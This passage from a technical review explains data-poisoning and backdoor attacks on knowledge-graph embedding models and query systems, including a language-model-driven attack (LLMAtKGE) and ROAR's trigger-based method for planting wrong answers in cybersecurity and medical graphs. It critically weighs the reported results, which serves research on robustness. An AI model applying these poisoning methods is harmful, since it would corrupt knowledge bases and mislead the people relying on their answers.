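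Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that failure occurs because many of the TransE targets involve hierarchies, such as one thing being part of another. Deleting a link breaks the hierarchy, but adding a link with a different entity leaves the original structure in place for TransE to use.

More computation also brought little benefit. Influence functions took about 79 minutes to choose deletions for 100 DistMult targets on WN18RR, while cosine similarity took less than a tenth of a second and its deletions did slightly more damage.

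### How much of the drop does the false triple cause?

*LLMAtKGE* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with one edit per target, using only facts that all four models ranked first. It also tested its own method, which doesn't need the embedding model's gradients. A language model chooses one entity from a short list of well-connected entities two or three hops from the target, and that entity replaces one end of a triple near the target. The table shows MRR after one triple was added per target. MRR was 1.00 before the addition.

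| Graph and model | Random | Direct attack | Influence functions | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
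| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The direct attack was rarely much better than adding a random triple. Influence functions clearly helped in two of the eight cases. The language model's choices were clearly better on WN18RR for every model except TransE, and on FB15k-237 mainly for TransE. Attacks that use logical rules, which the next section covers, did somewhat better in a few cases. Deletions again did much more damage on WN18RR, where DistMult fell to 0.21 when the language model chose which triples to delete.

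As the column for random additions shows, adding one random triple per target cut MRR on FB15k-237 by a quarter to a third. Where the random triples went hardly mattered in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments. DistMult's MRR fell to 0.65 when they were near the targets and to 0.66 when they were anywhere in the graph. It's hard to see how 100 random triples among 272,115 could do that by moving the vectors that determine the targets' scores.

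Retraining probably causes much of the drop. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, 2026) trained seven models repeatedly on the same data and changed only the random seed, which determines choices such as the starting vectors. MRR barely changed, but for most models and graphs, about 40% of the top-ranked answers differed between two runs. Switching to a different graphics card had a similar effect. TransE was more stable, with at least 80% of its top answers unchanged, and it also had the smallest drop from random additions on FB15k-237.

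Average MRR can stay steady under such reshuffling because some correct answers rise while others fall. In these attack experiments, however, every target starts in first place and can only fall, so the attacks should be compared with random edits or with a model retrained on the unchanged graph. By that standard, most added triples had little effect on FB15k-237. The results on WN18RR are more convincing, because random additions left three of the four models at 0.97 or higher.

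Retraining doesn't always cause this much disruption. In *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025) deleted triples to test 50 top-ranked ComplEx predictions on FB15k-237. After one deletion per prediction, 80% still ranked first when the triple was chosen by Zhang and colleagues' method, and 96% when it was chosen by CRIAGE, so retraining alone can have displaced very few answers. On the same model and graph, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that only 47% stayed first after deletions chosen by Zhang and colleagues' method, and only 51% after random ones. The training set-up evidently matters a lot, so drops reported in different papers aren't directly comparable.

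Lonardi and colleagues also point out that MRR is most sensitive to changes near the top of the ranking. A fall from first to second place lowers a prediction's reciprocal rank by 0.5, compared with about 0.17 for a fall from second to third. They recommend also reporting the average change in rank, although one extreme case can distort that figure.

Larger random changes don't necessarily do much harm either. Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks*, replaced heads or relations in a random share of the training data. Across five models and five datasets, the overall effect was small, and some initially weak models improved.

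These attack experiments use small graphs. The largest, YAGO3-10, has well under 1% as many entities as Freebase. *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024), a survey, describes research on how well these models withstand deliberate attacks as in its infancy.

### From rankings to answers

Some practical questions are already link prediction problems. *Athena* (2026) predicts the missing tail of a triple to find which software libraries a security flaw affects. If an attack pushes the right library down the list of predictions, the user gets a worse answer.

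The effect is less direct in other systems. An organisation may fill gaps in its graph by adding an embedding model's top-ranked predictions as new triples, which database queries and KG-RAG systems then use like any others. A false triple that changed a prediction could therefore produce a second false triple that the attacker never inserted, and deleting the first would not remove the second. Li and colleagues also cite question-answering systems from 2019 and 2020 that use embeddings.

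Few experiments follow an attack all the way to an answer. Zhao and colleagues note that most earlier research on poisoned graphs measured link prediction, which left the effect on KG-RAG unknown. There are several reasons why a drop in MRR might not carry over:

- The target facts in these experiments are missing from the training graph. If the graph does contain the right answer, a system that reads the graph directly can still find it, even when the embedding model ranks it badly.
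- The main results show how far the right answer falls, and an attacker may want one particular wrong answer to replace it. CRIAGE can promote a chosen false fact, but its reported results still measure the damage to the true ones.
- The false triple has to be in the data when someone retrains the model. An edit as short-lived as the one to Stan Lee's entry would affect an embedding model only if someone copied the training data before another editor reversed it.

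Tests on logical queries are closer to real question answering. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2021) tested attacks on embedding-based systems that answer such queries, and found that an attack was nearly as effective when the attacker had planned it on a different embedding model from the target system's.

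## How do relation patterns and logical rules show which false triples to add?

With gradient and influence methods, an attacker searches for the triples that would hurt a target most. The attacker can skip much of that search by using regularities the model has already learned. For example, a bank's graph might contain both (Karl, owns, Account 42) and (Account 42, owned by, Karl). After training on enough such pairs, an embedding model can predict one triple from the other, so adding a false "owned by" triple also makes the matching false "owns" triple look likely.

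### Three patterns and an attack that uses them

Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, built an attack on three patterns, written here with an arrow for "implies":

- Symmetry: (x, r, y) → (y, r, x). If Anna is married to Ben, then Ben is married to Anna.
- Inversion: (x, r′, y) → (y, r, x). If Anna is the parent of Ben, then Ben is the child of Anna.
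- Composition: (x, r₁, z) and (z, r₂, y) → (x, r, y). If Ben's mother is Anna and Anna's brother is Carl, then Ben's uncle is Carl.

The attacker picks a decoy, a wrong answer to promote above the right one. If the target is (Manchester, located in, Massachusetts), the decoy might be England. The attacker then adds triples that imply (Manchester, located in, England), but not that triple itself. After retraining, the model should score the decoy higher, perhaps above Massachusetts.

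The attacker leaves out the decoy triple because researchers score the models with filtered ranking, which ignores any answer already in the graph. A decoy added directly would therefore drop out of the ranking. Outside an experiment, someone who can add the decoy triple usually has no need for this indirect method. An exception can arise on a site such as Wikidata, where an attacker shut out of a protected page for Manchester could still add (England, contains, Manchester) to the page for England.

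For symmetry, the supporting triple is the decoy triple in reverse, (England, located in, Manchester). A person would find this absurd, and MaSS, an attack covered in a later section, is designed to avoid such obvious falsehoods. But DistMult gives both directions the same score, because multiplying numbers gives the same result in any order. With the DistMult vectors from the previous section, (1, 0) for Manchester, (1, 1) for "located in" and (1, 2) for England, both triples score 1. Training that raises one score raises the other by the same amount.

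For inversion, the attacker needs an opposite relation, such as "contains", and adds (England, contains, Manchester). The model's vectors show which relation to use. In a multiplicative model, the method assumes that multiplying the head by the relation gives roughly the tail. Multiplying the result by the inverse relation should lead back to the head, so the two relations must cancel out:

r ∘ r′ ≈ (1, 1, …) in multiplicative models, or r + r′ ≈ 0 in TransE

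Here ∘ means multiplying position by position. If "located in" has the vector (2, 0.5), a relation with the vector (0.5, 2) cancels it, because their product is (1, 1). In TransE, the opposite of (1, 0) is (−1, 0).

For composition, the attacker needs two relations that together amount to the target relation:

r₁ ∘ r₂ ≈ r in multiplicative models, or r₁ + r₂ ≈ r in TransE

Suppose that in TransE "in county" is (0.4, 1) and "part of" is (0.6, −1). Their sum is (1, 0), the vector for "located in" in the earlier TransE example. The attacker therefore adds (Manchester, in county, Greater Manchester) and (Greater Manchester, part of, England). The second triple is true, and if it is already in the graph, the attacker needs to add only the first. The method compares every pair of relations with the target relation. FB15k-237 has 237 relations, so it compares 56,169 pairs.

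Bhardwaj and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the decoy. The simplest takes the wrong answer ranked just below the right one, since its score is already close. Another takes the entity whose vector is least similar to the right answer's. The third converts scores into truth values between 0 and 1 and calculates how well the model already follows the pattern:

truth of the pattern = support × decoy − support + 1

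If the model scores the supporting triple 0.9 and the decoy triple 0.1, the resulting value is 0.19. If it scores both 0.9, the value is 0.91. The attacker chooses the decoy with the lowest value, where the model does not yet give a high score to the triple that the pattern implies. For composition, the attacker also chooses the middle entity with the highest value.

### Why symmetry worked best

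For each model, the researchers attacked every test fact it ranked in its top ten. These numbered 1,195 to 1,369 on WN18RR and 3,342 to 5,359 on FB15k-237. Each target had one decoy for its head and one for its tail, so symmetry and inversion required up to two false triples per target, and composition up to four. The table shows MRR on the targets under whichever method of choosing decoys did the most damage.

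| Graph and model | Before | Zhang and colleagues' attack | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
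| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Symmetry did the most damage, or tied for the most, in every row. For ComplEx on WN18RR, it cut the share of correct answers ranked first from 84% to 24%. The influence-based additions in the previous section damaged ComplEx much less on that graph, but they used one triple per target, while symmetry used two. Choosing the triples for all the targets on WN18 took 20 to 35 seconds with symmetry, compared with 82 to 667 seconds for Zhang and colleagues' attack.

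Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute this to how the models score triples. DistMult gives a triple and its reverse the same score, and the researchers argue that ComplEx and ConvE give the two similar scores. WN18RR probably makes the attack easier too, because it links many related words in both directions, which gives the models many symmetric examples to learn from.

The explanation is different for TransE, which can accept both a triple and its reverse only if the relation's vector is close to zero. For other relations, the false triple works by moving the target's head entity. In the earlier TransE example, England was at (1, 1) and "located in" was (1, 0), so (England, located in, Manchester) pulls Manchester towards (2, 1). If Manchester reaches that point, Manchester plus "located in" is (3, 1), which is far from both Massachusetts and England. The right answer scores worse, but the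 decoy does not become a good fit.

The inversion attack had little to exploit because neither graph contains inverse relations, so the researchers repeated the test on WN18, which does. On WN18, inversion was the most damaging attack on ComplEx, lowering MRR from 0.99 to 0.84, while symmetry lowered it to 0.89. Inversion still did little damage to DistMult and ConvE, so having inverse relations in the graph isn't enough to make the attack effective.

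The composition attack improved TransE on WN18RR, raising MRR from 0.36 to 0.53. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the graph had no composition patterns before the attack and that learning them helped TransE with both correct answers and decoys. But one version of the symmetry attack also raised TransE's MRR, to 0.57, and composition patterns can't explain that. TransE had ranked only 3% of these targets first before the attack, so almost any change to its training may have had room to help.

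On FB15k-237, false triples chosen using inversion and composition patterns did about as much damage as random additions. As in the previous section's experiments, the main results measure how far the right answers fell in the ranking, not how often a decoy ranked first.

### Learning rules from the whole graph

The attacks above need a list of targets and a trained model to study. *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who has neither and sees only the training graph, but wants the model to do worse on whatever people later ask it.

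The attack uses logical rules, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A reliable rule might state that someone born in a city was also born in the country where the city is located. An unreliable one might state that someone who studied in a city was born in that city's country. The attack strengthens unreliable rules. For example, a false triple stating that the Canadian film director James Cameron was born in the United States could support the second rule.

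1. A rule-learning program called NCRL samples paths through the graph and learns which single relation each path tends to imply.
2. For each relation, the attacker takes the ten rules with the lowest confidence.
3. In each rule, the attacker replaces one relation with another that often occurs on the same entities. A random replacement could produce a rule that matches nothing, such as one requiring a birthplace to have a job.
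4. The attacker applies the corrupted rules to the graph and adds a sample of the false triples they produce.

An attacker who deletes triples instead of adding them chooses those that the most reliable rules predict correctly, since those triples are the evidence for the rules.

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models, mainly with false triples limited to 10% of the number of training triples, or about 27,000 on FB15k-237 and 8,700 on WN18RR. The table shows MRR over all the test facts.

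| Model | WN18RR: before | Random additions | Corrupted rules | FB15k-237: before | Random additions | Corrupted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| DistMult | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| ComplEx | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| R-GCN | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| CompGCN | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
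| RNNLogic | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| NCRL | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

On WN18RR, corrupted rules damaged DistMult and ComplEx far more than random triples. DistMult's Hits@10 fell only from 53% to 48%, which means many correct answers ranked lower but stayed in the top ten. The choice of replacement relation in step 3 mattered a great deal, as DistMult's MRR stayed at 0.40 with random replacements.

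On WN18RR, the attack hardly affected R-GCN and CompGCN, which are graph neural networks that build each entity's vector from those of its neighbours. On FB15k-237, corrupted rules were never much better than random triples for any model. Zhao and colleagues attribute the larger drops on WN18RR to its having fewer facts per entity.

NCRL's Hits@10 on WN18RR fell from 61% to 44%, a 28% loss and the largest relative drop from adding triples. The attacker planned this attack with NCRL's own rules, so it isn't a fair test of attacking an unknown model. But when the attacker used RNNLogic's rules instead, NCRL's Hits@10 still fell to 48%.

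Zhao and colleagues also compared their additions with Bhardwaj and colleagues' composition attack on TransE, allowing both the same number of triples. On facts that TransE ranked in its top ten, their method lowered MRR from 0.42 to 0.37 on WN18RR, and the composition attack lowered it to 0.40. They didn't run the symmetry attack, which had been much stronger in Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests.

### How much does choosing the triples help?

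*Robustness Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Models Under Non-targeted Attacks* (Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) studies random damage, the natural comparison for an untargeted attack. In the 2024 version of this work, Kapoor and colleagues found that random errors in the graph usually caused a clear decline only when they affected 32% or more of the data. On FB15k-237, two models began to decline when errors affected 8% of the data, while on NELL-995-h100 errors had almost no effect at any level.

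These percentages aren't directly comparable with Zhao and colleagues' 10%, because Kapoor and colleagues corrupted existing examples inside each training batch, while Zhao and colleagues added triples to the stored graph. Someone who can only edit the graph cannot change individual batches.

Kapoor and colleagues found that flipping labels was far more destructive. Each of their training examples pairs a head and a relation with a label for every entity, which is 1 if the entity is a correct tail and 0 if it is not. Flipping the labels for Einstein's birthplace would teach the model that he was born everywhere except Ulm. On WN18RR, one such flip adds over 40,000 false facts to a graph of about 87,000 triples. Even the lowest flipping rate brought MRR close to zero on the three larger graphs, but this shows little about attacks limited to a few edits.

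Memariani, Sharma and colleagues compared chosen and random errors more directly in *When Confidence Turns Against You*. They replaced 2%, 4% or 6% of the training triples with false ones, taken either at random or from one of ten groups sorted by the model's score. When they replaced 2% of the training triples in NELL-995-h100, DistMult's MRR fell by 0.2% with random false triples and by 6.3% with those from the most damaging group.

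Part of that gap is due to the method of comparison, because the worst of ten results will usually look worse than a single random one. The significance tests are more informative. The clearest advantages over random errors came from triples with fairly high scores in graphs with many facts per entity, but more often from triples with low scores in sparser graphs. The researchers did not test Zhao and colleagues' attack, partly because its code was not public, so it is unclear whether rules are a better guide than scores.

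*Mind The Margins* (Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that the most damaging false triples were usually those the model considered least likely. Each false triple kept the head and relation of a real triple but had a different tail. Adding triples with high-scoring tails often improved the model's MRR, perhaps because some of these triples were true facts missing from the graph. An attacker who only wants to degrade a model should therefore prefer implausible triples, although these may also be the easiest to notice.

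On WN18RR with a 10% budget, the most damaging additions in *Mind The Margins* lowered DistMult's MRR by 3.6%, while Zhao and colleagues' corrupted rules lowered it by 38%. The training set-ups differ, but a gap this large suggests that thousands of false triples do more harm when they repeat the same false patterns than when they are merely implausible.

### A language model that picks the edits and gives reasons

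*LLMAtKGE*, the method from the previous section in which a language model chooses the edits, is a black-box attack, meaning it doesn't use the embedding model's vectors or gradients. Li and colleagues presented each decision as a multiple-choice question and asked the language model to explain its answer.

The list of options has to be short because a whole graph would not fit into the prompt, and long lists made the model switch back and forth between options. Li and colleagues therefore narrow the candidates in two ways.

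To find the existing triple that best supports a target, the researchers start with triples that share an entity with it. A second language model, which they trained to tell true triples from false ones, ranks these by similarity to the target. This model also receives information about entities several hops away. They tried shortlists of between 3 and 30 triples.

An addition also needs a replacement entity, which comes from the short list of well-connected entities in the previous section. Li and colleagues build that list using three measures of centrality. PageRank measures how often a random walk through the graph would reach an entity, betweenness measures how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and closeness measures how short its paths to others are. Combining the top 30 entities on each measure gave an average of 46 candidates on one graph and 58 on the other.

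For additions, Li and colleagues' language model was not clearly better than AnyBURL, an older black-box attack that uses learned rules to find the triple that best explains a prediction. The language model did more damage in three of eight cases, did less in three and tied in two. On WN18RR, for example, AnyBURL's additions lowered ComplEx's MRR to 0.82, compared with 0.91 for the language model's. The language model did more damage in six of the eight cases than PLM-Attack, an earlier black-box attack that uses a smaller language model to find similar triples. It was better than both at deletions on WN18RR, where it lowered ConvE's MRR to 0.14, compared with 0.20 for PLM-Attack and 0.22 for AnyBURL.

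The language model's reasons for deletions are sometimes convincing. In one case, the target triple stated that "feverish" is a related form of "pyrexia", a medical word for fever. The model chose to delete the reverse triple because, it explained, the two triples support each other. This is the symmetry pattern, and it fits how DistMult scores triples. But the prompt included a worked example that recommended deleting a reversed triple, so the model may have just followed that example. The reasoning in the printed example supports option 1, but the answer is given as 3, which may be a misprint.

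The language model also made a mistake in its reasoning. It correctly read one triple as stating that hyperpyrexia is a type of pyrexia, but then misread the direction of the same relation in the next triple and suggested that that triple might be wrong.

The language model's reasons for additions are less convincing. To weaken the same target, it chose "unfitness" as the replacement entity on the grounds that its adjective is "unfit" rather than "feverish", and that this mismatch should confuse the embedding model. But the embedding models under attack learn only from the graph's links and have no access to the words' spelling or meaning, so the mismatch can matter only if the links reflect it. Giving the language model descriptions of the entities didn't reliably help. In tests of deletions on WN18RR, the descriptions made the attack slightly weaker against three of the four models and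 stronger only against TransE.

Li and colleagues support the explanations with individual cases but do not test whether the stated reasons predict the damage. One way to test this would be to make the edits that the language model rejected and check whether they do less harm. A prediction from Bhardwaj and colleagues' explanation of why inversion failed has been tested. Their explanation implied that the attack should work on a graph with inverse relations, and on WN18, which is such a graph, it worked against ComplEx but not against DistMult or ConvE.

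## Can a few false facts redirect answers to multi-step logical queries?

The attacks in the last two sections target one missing link at a time. The question "how to mitigate the malware that targets BusyBox and launches DDoS attacks?" combines three links: from BusyBox to the malware, from DDoS to the same malware, and from the malware to its remedy. A false triple can redirect the answer only if its effect persists through every step of the calculation from the entities in the question to the remedy.

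### How a neural model works out the answer

A neural query model starts from the question's anchors, the entities it names, which here are BusyBox and DDoS. It then uses two operations. Projection follows a relation from one set of entities to another, for example from BusyBox to the malware that targets it. Intersection keeps only the malware that meets both conditions.

*Embedding Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs* (Hamilton, Bajaj and colleagues, 2018) introduced GQE, which stores the state of the calculation in a single vector. GQE projects by multiplying that vector by a matrix learned for the relation. It intersects by passing each condition's vector through a small neural network, combining the outputs (by averaging them, for instance) and multiplying the result by another learned matrix. It then ranks entities by how closely their vectors match the direction of the final one. The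 amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of relations in the question, which is not true of exact matching.

Query2Box, from the first section, uses a box instead of a single vector, so a condition that many entities meet can take up more space. Ren and colleagues define a box by its centre and its half-width, the distance it extends to each side. In one dimension, a box is a stretch of a number line. The BusyBox question might then go as follows (the numbers are invented).

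1. BusyBox is at 0. The relation "targeted by" adds 5 to the centre and 3 to the half-width, which gives a box from 2 to 8.
2. DDoS is at 1. The relation "launched by" adds 3 to the centre and 2 to the half-width, which gives a box from 2 to 6.
3. Intersection takes a weighted average of the two centres, 5 and 4. With equal weights, the new centre is 4.5. The new half-width must be less than the smaller of the two, say 1.5, so the box runs from 3 to 6. The malware Mirai, at 4, is inside it.
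4. The relation "mitigated by" adds 10 to the centre and 1 to the half-width, which gives a box from 12 to 17. The remedy "credential reset", at 14, is close to the centre and ranks first.

Distance inside the final box counts less in the ranking than distance outside it. Real models have hundreds of dimensions, and a neural network sets the weights in step 3.

Both models learn from questions and answers that the training program samples from the graph. A false triple can therefore change where the models place entities and also add wrong answers to the sampled questions. The attack described next is designed around only the first effect.

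### Moving an anchor to move the answer

Xi and colleagues call their attack ROAR, short for "Reasoning Over Adversarial Representations". In the BusyBox backdoor from the first section, the target answer is "credential reset". That is already the right answer to the DDoS question, because the malware is probably Mirai. It is wrong when the malware launches PDoS attacks, which permanently disable a device, because that malware is probably Brickerbot and resetting credentials does not stop it.

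In the number-line example, suppose PDoS is at 7, so that "launched by" leads to a box centred on 10. The average of 5 and 10 is 7.5, and "mitigated by" moves the centre to 17.5. If the right remedy for Brickerbot is at 18, it is 0.5 away and ranks well ahead of credential reset, which is at 14 and so 3.5 away. Suppose false triples then move BusyBox from 0 to −4. The box for BusyBox is now centred on 1 instead of 5, so the average falls to 5.5 and the final centre to 15.5. Credential reset is now 1.5 away and the right remedy 2.5 away, so the system recommends credential reset.

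An attacker using ROAR first works out where the vectors should go, then looks for triples that would put them there.

The attacker has a surrogate graph containing some of the same triples as the system's graph, but doesn't have the exact graph or the system's model. They know what kind of model the system uses (box embeddings, for instance), but not its size, its training questions or the questions people will ask. They train a surrogate model of the same kind on the surrogate graph.

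**The new positions.** The attacker samples questions from the surrogate graph, some with the trigger and some without, and adjusts the vectors of the trigger's anchors and their neighbours to minimise

loss = average of Δ(query, target answer) over questions with the trigger + λ × average of Δ(query, right answer) over all other questions

Δ is the distance between two vectors. The first term pulls the triggered questions towards the target answer. The second penalises movement that spoils answers to other questions, such as unrelated ones about BusyBox, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. All other vectors stay fixed, on the assumption that a few false triples have little effect on distant parts of a large graph.

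**The triples.** The attacker can't write a vector into someone else's system, only triples. So for each entity v that has moved, they try every relation r and every entity v′ that has stayed put, and score the resulting triple:

fit(v, r, v′) = −Δ(ψᵣ(v), v′)

where ψᵣ(v) is the point that the model reaches by following r from v's new position. A high score means that the triple would make sense if v really were there, so training on it should pull v in that direction. The attacker inserts the triples with the highest scores, up to the edit budget, which is 100 by default. Zhang and colleagues' benefit score, from the section on embedding models, also subtracted how well a triple fitted the old position. ROAR's score doesn't, so it may select some triples that fitted the old position almost as well and pull very little.

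Under the plausibility rule, the attacker may use a relation between two entities only if the graph already contains that relation between entities of the same two categories. For example, (DDoS, launched by, Brickerbot) passes because the graph already uses "launched by" to link other attacks to other malware. The rule would exclude CRIAGE's triple about a Polish district's gender. But it checks only categories, so a triple can pass even if the malware it names doesn't launch that attack.

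### What poisoning alone achieved

Xi and colleagues tested ROAR on a cybersecurity graph of about a million triples, a medical graph of 5.6 million, and the general-purpose Freebase and WordNet graphs. They used Query2Box for cybersecurity, GQE for medicine, and KG2E, which represents entities as probability distributions, for the other two. They removed the facts relevant to the test questions from the graphs, so the models had to predict missing links. The table shows the results of adding false triples without changing the questions, with both measures calculated for the planted answer.

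| Question | Trigger | Planted answer | Hits@5 before | Hits@5 after | MRR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Google Chrome | bypass a restriction | 5% | 55% | 0.39 |
| Mitigation | Google Chrome | download new Chrome release | 4% | 59% | 0.41 |
| Diagnosis | sore throat | cold | 2% | 37% | 0.27 |
| Treatment | sore throat | throat lozenges | 10% | 86% | 0.59 |
| Freebase | Doctor of Medicine | *The Communist Manifesto* | 0% | 62% | 0.47 |
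| WordNet | United Kingdom | United States | 0% | 50% | 0.34 |

These changes are large, but a planted answer in the top five isn't always ranked first. For treatment questions, the planted answer was in the top five 86% of the time and MRR was 0.59, so it can have ranked first at most about 52% of the time. If it had ranked first more often, MRR would have been above 0.59 even if all its other top-five appearances were in fifth place. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 25% for diagnosis and 30% to 43% for the other four. The planted answer would therefore reach an analyst who reads a shortlist much more often than a program that acts only on the top result.

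Some of the planted answers already fit the question, which may make them easier to promote. Throat lozenges, for example, are a reasonable suggestion for a sore throat, even though the system had usually ranked them low. The Freebase result suggests that a planted answer doesn't have to fit, since *The Communist Manifesto* has nothing to do with a medical degree and still reached the top five for 62% of questions.

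The attack barely affected questions without the trigger. Their MRR fell by at most 0.05 and their Hits@5 by at most 4 percentage points, so someone checking overall accuracy could easily miss the attack.

For comparison, the researchers adapted two link prediction attacks from earlier sections: Zhang and colleagues' attack, and Bhardwaj and colleagues' attack on relation patterns. Both used the same triggers, planted answers and budget as ROAR. The better of the two raised Hits@5 by 26 percentage points on treatment questions and 7 on vulnerability questions, and had no effect on mitigation questions. Both attacks move the anchor closer to the planted answer regardless of the rest of the question. ROAR probably does better because it chooses positions by running whole sample questions through the surrogate.

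When the attack aimed only to push down the right answers, without promoting a particular wrong one, their Hits@5 fell from 98% to 72% on vulnerability questions and from 67% to 33% on Freebase, but only from 78% to 68% on treatment questions. Treatment questions were therefore the hardest to disrupt this way, although they were the easiest to plant a specific answer in. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the medical graph, where each treatment is linked to 16.2 diagnoses on average, while each mitigation in the cybersecurity graph is linked to 0.64 vulnerabilities. Having many links may make it easier to get a planted treatment into the answers and harder to push the right one out.

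The attack also works when the graph lacks the entity in the middle of the question, such as a newly discovered flaw that malware exploits. With a quarter of the vulnerabilities and diagnoses removed, poisoning still raised Hits@5 by 50 percentage points on mitigation questions and 61 on treatment questions, compared with 55 and 76 when none were removed.

ROAR was much weaker on questions that ask for a relation instead of an entity, such as what effect a drug has on a disease. Its 2021 preprint, *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, tested these questions with 400 false triples. The share of questions for which the planted relation ranked first rose by only 10 percentage points for drugs and diseases, and by 3 for drugs and genes. ROAR attached the false triples to the category of nervous system drugs, so they were connected to individual drugs only indirectly.

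### Where the 97% comes from

Xi and colleagues write in their summary that ROAR misled the medical system over 97% of the time. That figure is the Hits@5 for treatment questions under a combined attack, in which the attacker also gets the user to ask a different question.

An attacker can redirect the answer by planting misleading evidence. For example, a malware author could make Brickerbot also launch remote code execution attacks, which an analyst would notice and include in the query. The analyst would then ask about malware that targets BusyBox and launches both PDoS and remote code execution attacks. The attacker chooses the extra evidence by working backwards from the desired answer, credential reset. Credential reset mitigates a malware called Miori, which launches remote code execution attacks, so adding that condition to the query makes credential reset a more likely answer.

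| Question | False triples only | Misleading evidence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 55% | 63% | 71% |
| Mitigation | 59% | 70% | 72% |
| Diagnosis | 37% | 42% | 52% |
| Treatment | 86% | 94% | 97% |
| Freebase | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| WordNet | 50% | 85% | 86% |

Misleading evidence alone was more effective than false triples alone in every case, and on treatment questions, adding false triples to the evidence gained only 3 percentage points. One reason is that the attacker can tailor the evidence to each question but must use the same false triples for all of them. Supplying that evidence requires influence over what the user observes, however, so the figures in the first column are the relevant ones for an attacker who can only edit the graph.

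The 2021 preprint has a similar mismatch between its stated success rates and its detailed results. It reports rates of over 99% for both cybersecurity and drug questions, again for a combined attack, but the detailed results reach that level only for vulnerability questions. For the two kinds of drug question, the planted relation's Hits@1 rose by at most 46 percentage points for one and 36 to 40 for the other.

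The second figure is a range because it is unclear whether the preprint's 0.40 includes the 4% of questions that already had that answer.

### Why extra conditions help and long paths hurt

The preprint also reports the results of poisoning alone by question shape. Each path in the table is one condition, a chain of relations from an anchor to the answer. The trigger was a one-step path from the Android operating system to a vulnerability. The figures are the planted answer's MRR, which was 0 before the attack.

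| Paths in the question | Longest path: 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The planted answer becomes harder to promote down each column, as the number of conditions grows. The averaging step in Query2Box shows why. In the number-line example, moving BusyBox by 4 moved the centre by 2, because BusyBox supplied one of two equally weighted conditions. With five such conditions, the same move shifts the centre by only 0.8. A centre at 17.5 would move to 16.7, which is still closer to the right remedy at 18 than to credential reset at 14.

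In each row, longer paths make the attack stronger, but nearly all of the increase comes with the second step. Each projection is an approximation, so errors build up along a path, and in Query2Box each projection also widens the box. A long path therefore constrains the answer less, which gives the attacker's corrupted short path more influence.

The number of steps and conditions in a question also affects accuracy when there is no attack. On FB15k-237, Ren and colleagues found that Query2Box's Hits@3 was 47% for one-step questions, 24% for two steps and 19% for three. For questions that combine one-step conditions, it was 32% with two conditions and 45% with three.

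A longer trigger, by contrast, weakens the attack, because the false triples are close to the trigger's anchor and their influence fades with distance from it. In the preprint, poisoning alone became ineffective when the trigger began three or four steps from the answer. The most vulnerable questions therefore combine a short corrupted condition with a few long, loose ones.

Extra conditions give less protection against an attacker who will accept any wrong answer. For one-step paths, the right answer's MRR fell by 0.35 with three conditions and by 0.31 with seven.

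### When the surrogate is a poor match

In the main experiments, the surrogate graph contained 70% of the cybersecurity graph's triples and 50% of the others'. More overlap than this made little difference. On Freebase, cutting the overlap from 100% to 50% lowered Hits@5 by less than 15 percentage points. Success dropped sharply when the overlap fell below about 50% for cybersecurity or 30% for the other graphs. On Freebase, the loss for poisoning alone was then more than 39 points.

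The attack would probably be less effective in practice than in these tests. Xi and colleagues made each surrogate by deleting triples at random from the real graph, so it contained nothing the real graph lacked, and its gaps were spread evenly. A copy assembled from public reports would have extra facts, different names for the same entities, and whole topics missing. The researchers suggest that an attacker with no copy could build one by sending the system many simple queries and recording the answers, but they leave that for future work.

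Using a surrogate model of a different type from the target weakened the attack more. The researchers used GQE to plan attacks on Query2Box, and vice versa. The table shows how many percentage points poisoning alone added to the planted answer's Hits@5.

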